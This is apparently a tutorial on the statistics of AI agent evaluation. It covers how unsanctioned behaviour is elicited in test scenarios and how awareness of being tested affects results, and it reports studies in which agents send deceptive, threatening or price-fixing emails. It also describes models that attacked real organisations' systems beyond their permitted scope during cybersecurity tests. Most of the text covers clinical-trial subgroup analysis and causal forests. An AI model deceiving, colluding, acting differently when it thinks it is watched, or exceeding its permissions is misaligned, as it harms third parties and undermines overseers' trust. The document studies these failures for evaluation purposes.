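The researchers typically saw no unsanctioned behaviour in the first versions of the environments. They rewrote the environments until it appeared, sometimes trying around a dozen changes. This is a reasonable way to show that a failure is possible, but using the same scenario to find out why the failure happens is a mistake known as circular analysis.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of runs whether or not the scenario includes a threat to shut it down. Researchers write 20 versions with the threat and run each 20 times. By chance, the worst version will show about three cases of misbehaviour on average. They keep that version, remove the threat and run it 20 more times. The expected result is now one case, so the threat seems to have tripled the rate, but the drop is another example of regression to the mean.

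More runs would solve that problem, but circular analysis can also mislead when the higher rate is real. One version might really make the model misbehave 15% of the time, but only because of an odd combination of details. Changing almost any detail would then lower the rate, so researchers who changed only the threat would wrongly conclude that the model was trying to preserve itself.

To reduce this risk, Järviniemi and colleagues tested their rewrites on randomly chosen models and random combinations of the 12 factors, and looked for rewrites that raised the average rate. This makes it less likely that a scenario works only when, say, the model is under threat. They also registered their main questions in advance.

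Some circularity remains, because the random choices favoured conditions that the researchers expected to cause misbehaviour. A stated goal was present in 89% of runs and a goal conflict in 75%, while only 15% had an instruction to avoid unwanted or misaligned actions. Rewrites that worked in the common conditions were more likely to be kept, which could exaggerate the effects of these factors. The researchers think the bias is small. Their results give this some support, because whether the action would work was split just as unevenly, at 85% to 15%, and had little effect. These safeguards make comparisons within the environments fairer, but they don't make the environments resemble ordinary work.

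### Awareness of being tested

A model may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues searched the written reasoning of some models for signs of this suspicion and found the most in the Claude 4.5 models. Claude Opus 4.5 expressed at least some suspicion in 30% of the runs they checked. It behaved in an unsanctioned way in only two environments, an email-assistant environment where it expressed suspicion in 69% of the checked runs and the chip-purchase environment where it did so in 6%.

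The data were too weak to show whether suspicion changed what the models did. Models also don't write down everything that affects their behaviour, so a model may be suspicious during a run without saying so.

Goal conflicts made the model somewhat more likely to suspect that it was in a test, at most doubling the odds. Part of a conflict's effect on behaviour may therefore come from this suspicion. In real work, a similar conflict might cause no suspicion and have a different effect.

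### Stakes, tools, language and instructions

Smaller studies have found effects that change direction from one setting to another. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, told two models not to transfer more than $1,000 at a time and not to split larger transfers to get around the limit. They then phrased requests for transfers in five ways:

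| Share of runs breaking the rule, with tools | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 63% | 0% |
| Ambiguous description of the transfer | 85% | 76% |
| Arithmetic needed first | 82% | 57% |
| Claim of special authority | 44% | 26% |
| High-stakes emergency | 12% | 18% |

Compared with a plain request, an emergency lowered Llama's rate by 51 points and raised Mistral's by 18. The effects go in opposite directions whether they are measured as differences or ratios, so the choice of scale can't explain the reversal. Both models are old and fairly weak, though, so this is better evidence that such reversals happen than of how current agents respond to high stakes.

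Yu and colleagues also gave the models the same prompts without tools. Llama never suggested breaking the rule, so it would have looked perfectly safe in a text-only test. Mistral suggested breaking it in up to 18% of answers, depending on the kind of request, which contradicts the paper's summary that both models complied perfectly. Violations were also judged by the models' words without tools and by their actions with them, so the comparison can't show how much of the increase comes from the tools themselves.

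Safety instructions may work differently in different languages. In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, Fukui (2026) simulated groups of ten agents and varied how many had them. Groups with more instructed agents scored lower on an index of harmful group behaviour in English but higher in Japanese. The English result was very strong and held in three model families. The Japanese result was weaker (p = 0.038) and appeared in only one family. Fukui devised the index, so other researchers would need to repeat the result with a different measure before anyone relied on it.

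An agent's rate of unsafe behaviour can depend heavily on its system prompt, the standing instructions from the company that deploys it. *History Anchors* (2026) measured models' choices in scenarios where the record of earlier actions already included unsafe ones. It reports that a single sentence asking models to stay consistent with that record moved several leading ones from almost never choosing an unsafe action to nearly always choosing one.

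### A simulation without a trap

All these scenarios put some deliberate pressure on the model. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) instead studied a business simulation not tuned to produce misbehaviour. In each of 20 simulated years, several agents ran competing vending-machine businesses and could email each other. Their instructions were to make a profit and didn't mention honesty or collusion.

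A judge model, helped by automatic checks against the simulation's records, classified 12.6% of the 2,583 emails as misaligned (95% interval 8.9% to 16.6%). These emails contained false claims, manipulation, threats or proposals to fix prices. The rate per agent was much higher, with 75% of agents sending at least one such email during their year. Such emails appeared in all 20 simulations.

About 65% of the misaligned emails contained false claims, many of which may have been mistakes. The judge found no clear intent to deceive in the available summaries of the agents' reasoning behind these claims, but the summaries are incomplete, so some claims could still have been deliberate. The judge may also have missed some misaligned emails. It agreed with a human on 92% of the 50 emails checked, but its reported accuracy implies that it caught only four of the seven that the human considered misaligned.

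Rates for the 13 models ranged from 3.5% to 38.1%, and the maker of the model explained little of this:

| Family | Models | Mean rate | Standard deviation between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5 | 15.2% | 12.7 points |
| Google | 4 | 11.9% | 4.6 points |
| OpenAI | 3 | 11.2% | 12.8 points |

The standard deviation within families averaged 10.0 points, compared with 2.2 points between the family means. This exaggerates the contrast, because averages vary less than individual models. Even if family made no difference, the means of groups of four models would have a standard deviation of about 5 points. The data therefore show no sign of differences between families, but three families are too few to rule them out. Some of the spread within families is also due to chance. For example, one model sent only 21 emails, so its rate has a standard error of about 7 points. Still, a company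 shouldn't assume that a new version will behave like the last one just because they have the same maker.

Agents were also more likely to send a misaligned reply if the other agent had sent a misaligned email among its last five. The odds were 1.65 times as high (1.25 to 2.18), which would raise a 10% chance to about 15.5%. The pattern held when Li and colleagues compared each agent only with itself. Models faced different opponents, which may explain part of the gap between two versions.

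Low stock was associated with odds 1.58 times as high, but the link was weaker and no longer clear when either of two other models judged the emails. Falling revenue showed no effect, though only 196 emails had the necessary data. None of these conditions was randomised. An agent low on stock may be having trouble for other reasons that also make its emails less accurate.

### Tests that reached real systems

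In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake left them connected. Anthropic had first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to think their targets were simulated. It then tested this explanation by replaying parts of the runs with edited evidence.

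Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. In replays, it acted against the target 69% of the time, and 67% of the time when given extra evidence that the company was real. A notice on the company's system saying that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and most of those cases were harmless reading. An explicit prohibition from the operator reduced the rate to zero. The model's behaviour seems to have depended on whether it believed it had permission, and hardly at all on whether it believed the target was real.

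Claude Mythos 5 kept stating that it was in a simulation, but its stated belief was a poor guide to what it would do. At one point in the replays, stronger evidence against a simulation made it acknowledge that the target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from 11%, yet it continued with its plan about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was live made it mostly stand down. Anthropic also showed separate copies of the model the original evidence one piece at a time, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly described the evidence that way after only about 1% of its actions.

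The replays also show that one run can be misleading. An internal research model originally stopped its attack when it realised that its target was real, but it backed off in only about 5% of replays from the same point. The timing of a reminder also mattered. Reminding Mythos 5 which systems were in scope stopped it in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. All these replays began partway through a run, so they may overstate how often a model would behave this way from a fresh start.

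Anthropic then built a simulation of the situation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, and this time they were right. They might therefore harm real systems less often than Mythos 5, or they might rarely do so at all.

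Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people or organisations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested. Evaluators can't simply adjust for this awareness, because it could make a model behave better if it suspects that someone is watching, or worse if it thinks nobody real will get hurt.

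### From built scenarios to everyday use

The rate of unsafe behaviour in real use depends on the mix of situations an agent meets. A test scenario can estimate how likely unsafe behaviour is in one situation, but not how often that situation comes up. Suppose an agent misbehaves 80% of the time in a situation that occurs once in a million tasks, and 1% of the time in one that occurs once in a hundred tasks. The first situation would look worse in testing, but it would cause an average of 0.8 incidents per million tasks, while the second would cause 100.

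Researchers can also raise the rate of unsafe behaviour by making scenarios more extreme. In *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a program to sharpen the conflict between usefulness and safety in each scenario until a judge model scored the scenario above 9 out of 10. Most of the ten models tested misbehaved more than 65% of the time, but half of the actions on offer were harmful, so even an agent choosing at random would often have misbehaved. These results can reveal a weakness, but they give almost no indication of how often it would matter in ordinary work.

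Incident rates can differ widely even among cybersecurity tests of one company's models. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records of tests in which a model might have reached the internet. It found three incidents involving six runs, or about 0.004%. The rate in AISI's test was 21%, roughly 5,000 times higher. Neither figure is wrong, but one could not be used to predict the other. AISI ran one especially aggressive model with internet access every time, while many of Anthropic's runs probably never reached the internet. The two investigations may also have counted different things as incidents.

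The effects of changing a situation probably carry over to real use better than the rates of unsafe behaviour do. Goal conflicts usually increased unsanctioned behaviour across quite different models and simulated jobs, so it makes sense to look for such behaviour where an agent's instructions conflict with what its users want. The size of the increase is much less certain, because it shrank in the more capable models when the researchers removed four debatable environments. Changes in stakes, language and filler increased unsanctioned behaviour in some models or settings and reduced it in others, so a company would need to test those effects with its own agent.

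## Why subgroup findings often fail to hold up

ISIS-2, a trial reported in 1988, randomly gave patients with suspected heart attacks either aspirin or a placebo. Within a month, 804 of the 8,587 patients on aspirin had died of heart or blood-vessel problems, compared with 1,016 of the 8,600 on the placebo. But aspirin didn't seem to work for patients born under Gemini or Libra, of whom 150 died on aspirin and 147 on the placebo.

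The researchers didn't believe in the star-sign effect. According to *astrology aspirin and your heart*, a journal's editors or reviewers had asked for results by subgroup, and Richard Peto, one of the researchers, objected in principle to searching the data this way. He and his colleagues agreed, but only after publishing a breakdown by star sign. Peto (2011) explains in *Current misconception 3* that they calculated aspirin's effect for each of the 12 signs and then combined the least promising ones. At the other extreme, aspirin seemed to halve the death rate among Capricorns.

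Chance can easily produce this pattern, because with only about 150 deaths per sign, the estimates vary a lot. Even if aspirin worked equally well for everyone, the two signs out of 12 with the worst results would, on average, show almost no benefit.

People make similar claims about agents, for example that a new version helps in Python but not in Rust, or helps only experienced users. These are claims about interactions, and they can go wrong in the same ways as claims about patients, even though they sound more plausible than claims about star signs.

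### Many comparisons

Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the chance of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if there is no real difference. When there is no real difference, a single test therefore has a 5% chance of a false positive. With 20 such independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

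For example, investigators in a trial of carotid endarterectomy, an operation that clears a neck artery to prevent strokes, checked more than 20 patient characteristics and found that surgery seemed to help less in patients on low-dose aspirin. Other researchers later randomly assigned surgical patients to low or high doses of aspirin and found the opposite, as Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues (2020) recount in *Instrument for the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses (ICEMAN)*.

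An evaluator who compares two agent versions by language, codebase size, test coverage and user experience can quickly reach 20 tests. The 64% chance of at least one false positive in 20 tests is only approximate for agents, because characteristics such as language and codebase size often overlap, so the tests aren't independent. Combining characteristics produces far more subgroups. The National Academy of Medicine's *Caring for the Individual Patient* (2019) points out that ten yes-or-no characteristics define over 1,000 subgroups, and 20 define over a million.

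The simplest correction is to divide the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each p-value must be below 0.0025, which keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%. The correction makes real differences harder to detect, so it is better to run fewer tests.

Each cut-off tried when defining a subgroup is another comparison, and these comparisons are easy to overlook. In a breast cancer trial, researchers tested whether the drug everolimus worked better in patients whose tumours had more stable chromosomes. They tried different cut-offs on a stability score and chose the one that made the two groups look most different, which Schandelmaier and colleagues give as an example of an arbitrary cut-off. An evaluator makes the same mistake by trying 10,000, 20,000 and 50,000 lines of code as the definition of a "large" codebase and reporting whichever gives the biggest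 gap. It is safer to fix the cut-off in advance, or to use no cut-off and estimate how the effect changes across the whole range of sizes.

### Testing each group separately

In 1978, researchers reported that aspirin prevented strokes in men but not in women among patients who had had a minor stroke-like attack. Only 179 of the trial's 585 patients were women. According to *A Critical Examination of Subgroup Analyses*, the US drug regulator then approved aspirin for this purpose in men only, and did not include women until 1998. Later trials did not confirm the difference between the sexes.

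A significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another don't show that the groups differ. Suppose a new agent version raises the success rate by 8 percentage points in Python and 5 points in TypeScript, each with a standard error of 3 points. Only the Python gain is significant, at 2.7 standard errors from zero compared with 1.7 for TypeScript. But the difference between the gains is only 3 points, with a standard error of √(3² + 3²), or 4.2 points, so there is little evidence that the version helps Python more.

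It is easy to conclude wrongly that two subgroups differ because only one shows a significant improvement. Suppose a test has an 80% chance of detecting an overall improvement, and the improvement is the same in both halves of the data. Each half then has about a 51% chance of showing a significant improvement, so exactly one of them will do so about half the time. *Subgroup analyses in randomized trials* (Brookes, Whitely and colleagues, 2004) simulated trials in which the treatment worked equally well in both groups. Depending on the trial's characteristics, between 7% and 64% showed a significant effect in only one group.

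The right approach is an interaction test, which compares the two effects directly, as in the calculation with the 4.2-point standard error. In the same simulations, interaction tests gave false positives at about the intended rate.

### Why interactions need so much data

Interaction tests are reliable but weak. To see why, suppose an evaluator gives half of N tasks to the old version and half to the new one, and the outcomes have a standard deviation of σ. The variance of a mean is σ² divided by the number of tasks, and the variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances. The overall effect therefore has a variance of

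σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2) = 4σ²/N.

Now split the tasks into two equal groups, such as Python and TypeScript. Each group has N/2 tasks, so the effect within it has a variance of 8σ²/N. The interaction is the difference between the two effects, so its variance is

8σ²/N + 8σ²/N = 16σ²/N.

That is four times the variance of the overall effect, so the standard error is twice as large. Detecting an interaction as large as the overall effect requires halving the standard error, which takes four times as many tasks. An interaction half as large takes 16 times as many. The statistician Andrew Gelman made this point in a blog post, *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018), and explained it again in a follow-up (2023).

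If an agent succeeds about 80% of the time, an evaluator needs roughly 2,000 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point overall gain. Detecting a 5-point difference in gain between two groups of equal size takes about 8,000 tasks, and detecting a 2.5-point difference takes about 32,000.

Interactions are harder to detect when the groups are unequal in size. If a fraction q of the tasks belongs to one group, the variance of the estimated interaction is 1/(q(1 − q)) times that of the estimated overall effect. For a language that makes up 10% of tasks, detecting an interaction as large as the overall effect takes about 11 times as many tasks as detecting the overall effect, compared with four times as many when the groups are equal.

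A study with an 80% chance of detecting the overall effect has only a 29% chance of detecting an interaction of the same size. Brookes and colleagues found this in simulations, and the formula gives the same answer. For an interaction half as large, the chance is about 11%, not much higher than the 5% false positive rate.

### Exaggerated effects

When a test has little chance of detecting a real difference, the differences it detects are usually exaggerated. In the last example, the true interaction is only 0.7 standard errors, but an estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant. Every significant estimate is therefore at least 2.8 times the true size, and the average is about 3.5 times the true size. About one in 28 significant estimates has the wrong sign.

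The result for Capricorns was exaggerated in this way. Aspirin appeared to halve their death rate, but the overall reduction was 23%, so it would be foolish to expect a halving in the next trial.

Suppose an evaluator ranks 30 repositories by how much a new version of an agent helped, then reports the gain in the top five. Regression to the mean will make the reported gain too high. Bi and colleagues warn that the usual margins of error don't account for this selection and make the evidence look stronger than it is. The evaluator can avoid the problem by running new tasks in those five repositories and reporting only the new results.

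### Grouping by something the treatment changed

Sometimes a subgroup finding is wrong even with unlimited data. In a trial of intensive insulin treatment in hospital, the treatment seemed to raise deaths among patients who spent less than three days in intensive care and lower deaths among those who stayed longer. But the treatment also shortened stays. Schandelmaier and colleagues explain that a patient who didn't get it had to be healthier to leave within three days, so the short-stay patients in the two arms weren't comparable.

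With agents, the same thing can happen if an evaluator groups results by session length. Suppose a new version is faster than the old one but equally likely to succeed, and there are equal numbers of three kinds of task:

| Task | Success rate, either version | Session with old version | Session with new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | Short | Short |
| Medium | 75% | Long | Short |
| Hard | 40% | Long | Long |

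In short sessions, the old version succeeds on 95% of tasks and the new one on 85%. In long sessions, the figures are 57.5% and 40%. The new version looks worse in both groups, although both versions succeed on 70% of tasks overall and the new one saves time.

The number of tool calls, the user's messages after the agent has started and the size of the finished patch all have the same problem. Evaluators should group tasks by facts fixed before anyone assigned a version, such as the language of the repository or the user's earlier experience. If session length matters, they can group tasks by a prediction of it made before assignment.

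### How often subgroup claims survive

*Evaluation of evidence of statistical support and corroboration of subgroup claims* (Wallach et al., 2017) checked 117 subgroup claims from the abstracts of 64 randomised trials. Only 46 were supported by a significant interaction test. Of these, the original researchers had planned 13 in advance and corrected one for multiple testing. Other researchers had properly tried to confirm only five, and none of those attempts found a significant difference.

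Only five of the 46 claims had been checked, which may be the more striking finding. Five checks are too few to settle much, and a later trial can also miss a real interaction if it has too little data. But whenever Wallach and colleagues could compare an original claim with a later meta-analysis (a combined analysis of several trials), the effect had shrunk.

Research practice doesn't seem to have improved much. *Differential Treatment Effects of Subgroup Analyses in Phase 3 Oncology Trials* (Sherry, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) examined 379 large cancer trials published between 2004 and 2020. The trials evaluated 4,148 subgroup effects, and only one trial corrected for the number of tests. In 55 trials, the researchers claimed that the treatment worked differently in different patients, but more than half of those trials had no interaction test. Researchers whose trials missed their main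 goal also analysed about two more subgroups on average, perhaps because they were looking for a positive result.

Sherry and colleagues rated the credibility of the 101 claims in these trials. Their ratings were high for none, moderate for 7 and low or very low for 94. A low rating doesn't mean a claim is false, but one of their examples failed a direct test. In a stomach cancer trial called ARTIST, adding radiotherapy to chemotherapy made no overall difference but seemed to help patients whose cancer had reached the lymph nodes. A second trial tested the combination in only those patients and found no difference.

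No one seems to have done a similar count for claims about agents. There is little reason to expect a better record, because evaluators can split agent results in even more ways and seldom publish an analysis plan beforehand.

### Prespecification and ICEMAN

The main remedy is to write down the subgroup, the outcome and the expected direction before seeing the results. A subgroup difference is much more credible if someone correctly predicted its direction than if the plan was only to "look at language". In one trial, researchers expected the drug vasopressin to help most in severe septic shock (a collapse of blood pressure caused by infection), but it appeared to help most in milder cases. Schandelmaier and colleagues treat the failed prediction as a reason to doubt that the drug works better in milder cases.

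Prespecifying subgroup analyses protects against false positives only if the list is short. Someone who plans 20 analyses in advance has the same 64% chance of at least one false positive as someone who thinks of them afterwards. Peto recommends one planned subgroup analysis and says that protocols with several can still give seriously wrong answers.

Sherry and colleagues made their ratings with ICEMAN, a checklist for judging subgroup claims from randomised trials. Raters first check whether the characteristic was fixed before patients were assigned to a treatment. They then answer five questions: whether the researchers predicted the direction of the subgroup difference, whether earlier evidence supports the claim, whether chance could explain it, whether the researchers tested only a few characteristics, and whether they avoided arbitrary cut-offs.

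Each question has four possible answers. For the question about chance, the answers depend on the p-value of the interaction test, with boundaries at 0.05, 0.01 and 0.005. If two answers definitely reduce credibility, the overall rating should usually be no higher than low. If every answer counts against the claim or is unclear, the rating is very low, meaning less than 25% confidence that the difference is real. For low and very low ratings, ICEMAN's advice is to use the overall effect for every subgroup.

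### Is the new version worse in Rust?

Suppose a company randomly assigns 2,000 tasks to the old version of its agent and 2,000 to the new one. The overall success rate rises from 80% with the old version to 82% with the new one. In Rust repositories, which supply 200 of each version's tasks, it falls from 80% to 73%, while elsewhere it rises from 80% to 83%. An analyst concludes that the new version is worse in Rust.

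The change in Rust is 10 points below the change elsewhere, with a standard error of 4.4 points, so the interaction test gives a p-value of about 0.02. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the company compared each of 12 languages with the rest. If the new version helps equally in all of them, the chance that at least one comparison would give a p-value this small is about 25%.

The company then runs a second test, after writing down that it expects the new version to do worse in Rust. It randomly assigns 2,000 new Rust tasks and 2,000 other tasks to either the old or the new version. The old version succeeds on 80% of tasks in both groups, while the new version succeeds on 75% of the Rust tasks and 83% of the others.

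| ICEMAN question | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company predict the direction? | No | Yes, in a dated plan |
| Does earlier evidence support the claim? | No | Some, from the first test |
| Could chance explain it? | Probably (p = 0.02) | Unlikely (p = 0.002) |
| Did it test only a few characteristics? | No, 12 languages without correction | Yes, only Rust |
| Did it avoid arbitrary cut-offs? | Not applicable | Not applicable |
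| Credibility | Very low | High |

The estimated fall in Rust has shrunk from 7 points to 5, as one would expect after picking the most worrying of 12 languages.

For agents, the checklist should also include how many repositories the tasks came from, because tasks from the same repository aren't independent. If all the Rust tasks came from three repositories, the p-value of 0.002 would be far too small, and one repository with an unusual build system could have caused the result. The same result across 60 repositories would be much better evidence about Rust.

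Even then, the company wouldn't know whether the problem comes from the language itself or from something else about Rust projects. This matters to the developers who have to fix it, but not to a manager who only has to decide which version to use for Rust.

### Risk modelling and effect modelling

Another weakness of looking at one characteristic at a time is that every patient belongs to many subgroups at once. A drug may work well in women, badly in the elderly and about as well as average in people with diabetes, and an elderly woman with diabetes belongs to all three groups. *The Predictive Approaches to Treatment effect Heterogeneity (PATH) Statement* (Kent, Paulus and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways to take many characteristics into account together.

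In risk modelling, the analyst predicts each patient's risk of a bad outcome from their characteristics, ignoring which treatment they received. The analyst then divides patients into, say, four groups by predicted risk and estimates the treatment effect in each. This replaces dozens of subgroup tests with one.

Grouping by risk works well because risk tends to be very uneven. In heart attack data that David Kent presented to the National Academy of Medicine, average mortality was 6%, but it was 1% in the lowest-risk quarter of patients and 16% in the highest. Suppose an agent's failures are spread across tasks in the same way, and a company adds a checking step that prevents a quarter of failures but spoils 1% of all tasks. The step lowers the failure rate by 0.5 percentage points on average and by 3 points in the riskiest quarter, but raises it by 0.75 points in the safest quarter, so the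 company should use it only for risky tasks.

Something similar may have happened in DANAMI-2, a trial that compared clot-dissolving drugs with a procedure to reopen the artery after a heart attack. Its researchers split the 1,572 patients by one characteristic at a time and concluded that the procedure benefited everyone. A later analysis split the patients by predicted risk and found that high-risk patients benefited greatly, while the low-risk majority seemed to do slightly worse with the procedure. The harm was small enough that it could be due to chance, but low-risk patients clearly had much less to gain.

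Evaluators who group agent tasks by predicted risk of failure should base the prediction on earlier runs, or on facts about the task such as its length and language. If they call a task risky because the old version has just failed it, and then use the same runs to compare the versions, the new version will seem to help with risky tasks even if it is no better, because of regression to the mean.

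Effect modelling directly estimates how the treatment effect depends on patients' characteristics, usually by adding interaction terms to a regression. It can find differences unrelated to risk. For instance, a new agent version might mishandle one build tool on easy and hard tasks alike. But the method brings back the problems of weak tests and many comparisons. When two groups of researchers used it to analyse the same trial of blood thinners, one found that the effect varied between patients and the other found no evidence that it did.

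That example comes from *Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs* (Selby, Maas and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed 65 reports that cited the PATH statement. The review judged 20 of 23 claims from risk modelling to be credible, compared with 10 of 31 from effect modelling. The comparison slightly favours risk modelling, because the criteria were adapted from ICEMAN and reward using a single characteristic chosen in advance, such as a risk score. More usefully, nine of the ten credible effect models had passed a test on patients who weren't used to build them. Evaluators of agents can do the same fairly easily by holding back some repositories for testing.

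*The PATH Statement Explanation and Elaboration Document* (Kent, van Klaveren and colleagues, 2020) advises caution when a treatment has no overall effect, because people are then tempted to hunt for a group in which it works. It makes an exception for treatments that can both cause and prevent the same outcome, as neck-artery surgery can with strokes. Agent upgrades also tend to help with some tasks and hurt others, so an overall effect of zero is a weaker reason to stop looking for subgroup differences with agents than with most drugs.

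### When a real harm looks like noise

Scepticism about subgroup findings can also do damage. Rothwell (2005), in *Subgroup analysis in randomised controlled trials*, argues that subgroup analyses are important when groups may differ greatly in their risk of a poor outcome, or when doctors doubt that a treatment helps a particular group. Peto, one of the strongest critics of these analyses, agrees that they may well miss real differences.

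In the CRASH-2 trial, tranexamic acid, a drug that helps blood to clot, reduced deaths from bleeding in injured patients overall, but the effect depended on when they received it. Compared with placebo, the risk of death from bleeding was 0.68 times as high when treatment began within an hour of injury, 0.79 times between one and three hours, and 1.44 times after three hours. The investigators had expected the benefit to shrink with time, but the apparent harm surprised them. Schandelmaier and colleagues mark the finding down for the number of analyses, but still rate it as moderately credible because the interaction's p-value was below 0.0001 and the trend was steady. A doctor who ignored all subgroup results would have kept giving the drug to patients who arrived late, possibly killing some of them.

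CRASH-2 had enough deaths to make the pattern clear, but evaluators of agents often won't have enough failures. Suppose a new version raises the rate of some destructive action from 1% to 5% in a small group of users, and the evaluator has 50 tasks with each version in that group. Fisher's exact test will find a significant difference only about 2% of the time, so an evaluator who dismisses differences that aren't significant will almost certainly miss this fivefold increase.

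A significance test takes no account of what each kind of mistake costs. Let P be the probability that the harm is real, C_miss the cost of ignoring a real harm, and C_false the cost of restricting the agent for nothing. Restricting it is the better choice when P × C_miss is greater than (1 − P) × C_false, or

P > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If a false alarm and a missed harm are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which is roughly where ICEMAN's advice changes from using the overall effect to using separate effects for each subgroup. If missing a real harm is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is about 5%.

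The claim from the first Rust test got a very low rating, so following ICEMAN would mean assuming that Rust gained 2 points like everything else. Partial pooling gives a less optimistic answer. If the true effects vary across languages with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best estimate for Rust is a loss of about 1 point, with about a 66% probability that the new version is worse there. If the standard deviation is only 1 point, that probability is about 6%. Both probabilities are above the 5% threshold, so if bad Rust code could do serious damage, the company should keep the old version for Rust until it has run the second test.

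A threshold this low will produce many false alarms when a company monitors hundreds of groups, and permanently restricting the agent for every flagged group would make it useless. The first response should take little effort and be easy to reverse, such as human review or a temporary return to the old version, while the evaluator collects new data from the same group. Collecting new data is much easier for agents than for patients. The second stomach cancer trial had to recruit and follow new patients, whereas an agent might complete 2,000 new tasks in a few days.

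Evaluators can also look at related events that happen more often than the harm. Peto suggests this for breast cancer, where recurrences can give more stable subgroup results than deaths. For an agent, blocked attempts to run a forbidden command may be common enough to compare between groups, while actual damage is too rare. This helps only if the attempts tend to rise and fall with the damage.

Reassuring claims about subgroups need a stricter standard than worrying ones. If an evaluator proposes removing a permission rule from one team's codebase because it prevented no incidents there, a mistake could expose the team to serious harm. *How to report and discuss subgroup analyses in clinical practice guidelines* sets out a strict procedure in which doctors generally reject a subgroup result unless the treatment also showed a meaningful benefit in the whole trial, the groups were fixed before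 randomisation and the interaction test showed a meaningful difference. Those conditions would be sensible for deciding where to relax a safety rule, but an evaluator who also applied them to warnings would discard most early signs of harm.

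## How causal forests estimate effects that differ between settings

The analyst who thought a new agent version was worse in Rust had compared only languages. But the effect of an upgrade might depend on a combination of characteristics that nobody thought to list in advance, such as a large codebase with few tests. A causal forest is a set of decision trees that estimates how a treatment effect changes with many measured characteristics at once. In *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*, Wager and Athey (2015) explain that they wanted such a method because naming subgroups in advance guards against chance findings but makes it hard to discover a strong effect that nobody expected.

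### A rollout to 300 repositories

Suppose a company has 300 repositories and collects 80 tasks from each, or 24,000 in total. For each task, the company tosses a coin to decide whether the old or the new version of its agent does it. Before the toss, it records four characteristics: the size of the repository, its main language, its test coverage (the share of the code that its tests run) and the user's number of previous sessions with the agent. The outcome is 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails. The company wants to estimate the conditional average treatment effect (CATE), which here is the average effect on the success rate of using the new version instead of the old one, for tasks with given values of the four characteristics.

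Few tasks, if any, will match on all four, so the estimate also has to use similar tasks. Older methods such as nearest-neighbour matching fix a measure of similarity in advance. They work well with a few characteristics but poorly with many, because almost no two tasks are close on everything. A causal forest learns from the data which characteristics matter for the effect, and gives most weight to past tasks that are close on those.

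The company sets aside 100 repositories for checking the results and grows the forest on the other 200.

### Choosing a split

A decision tree sorts tasks into groups, called leaves, using a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether test coverage is below 50%. In an ordinary tree, the algorithm picks the questions that best separate successes from failures. Athey and Imbens (2015), in *Recursive Partitioning for Heterogeneous Causal Effects*, changed the algorithm to pick questions that separate tasks with large treatment effects from tasks with small ones.

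To grow one tree, the algorithm draws 100 of the 200 repositories at random and divides them into two sets of 50. It uses only one set, with 4,000 tasks, to choose the splits. Suppose that in this set the old version succeeded on 1,416 of 2,000 tasks (70.8%) and the new one on 1,500 of 2,000 (75.0%), an effect of 4.2 points. Here are three of the possible splits:

| Split | Group | Tasks | Old version | New version | Effect in points |
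|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test coverage | Below 50% | 1,600 | 60.0% | 57.0% | −3.0 |
| | 50% or more | 2,400 | 78.0% | 87.0% | +9.0 |
| Size | Below 100,000 lines | 3,000 | 73.0% | 78.2% | +5.2 |
| | 100,000 lines or more | 1,000 | 64.2% | 65.4% | +1.2 |
| Language | Python | 2,000 | 80.0% | 84.4% | +4.4 |
| | Other | 2,000 | 61.6% | 65.6% | +4.0 |

Athey, Tibshirani and Wager (2016), in *Generalized Random Forests*, give each split the score

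Δ = (n₁ × n₂ / n²) × (τ̂₁ − τ̂₂)²,

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of tasks in the two groups, n is their sum, and τ̂₁ and τ̂₂ are the estimated effects. Coverage scores 0.4 × 0.6 × 12², or 34.6. Size scores 0.75 × 0.25 × 4², or 3.0, and language scores 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4², or 0.04. The algorithm therefore splits on coverage. An ordinary tree would have preferred language to size, because success rates are about 19 points higher in Python. But the upgrade helps Python and the other languages almost equally, so language is useless for this purpose.

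If the upgrade had the same effect everywhere and the tasks were independent, a split fixed in advance would still score about 2 on average by chance with this many tasks. The score for size is barely above 2, while the score for coverage is far above it.

The algorithm then repeats the search within each group and stops when the leaves are small. Athey and Imbens's own score also penalises splits that produce leaves whose effects are too uncertain. Software implementations use a faster approximation because they have to compare every possible threshold for every characteristic.

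### Honesty

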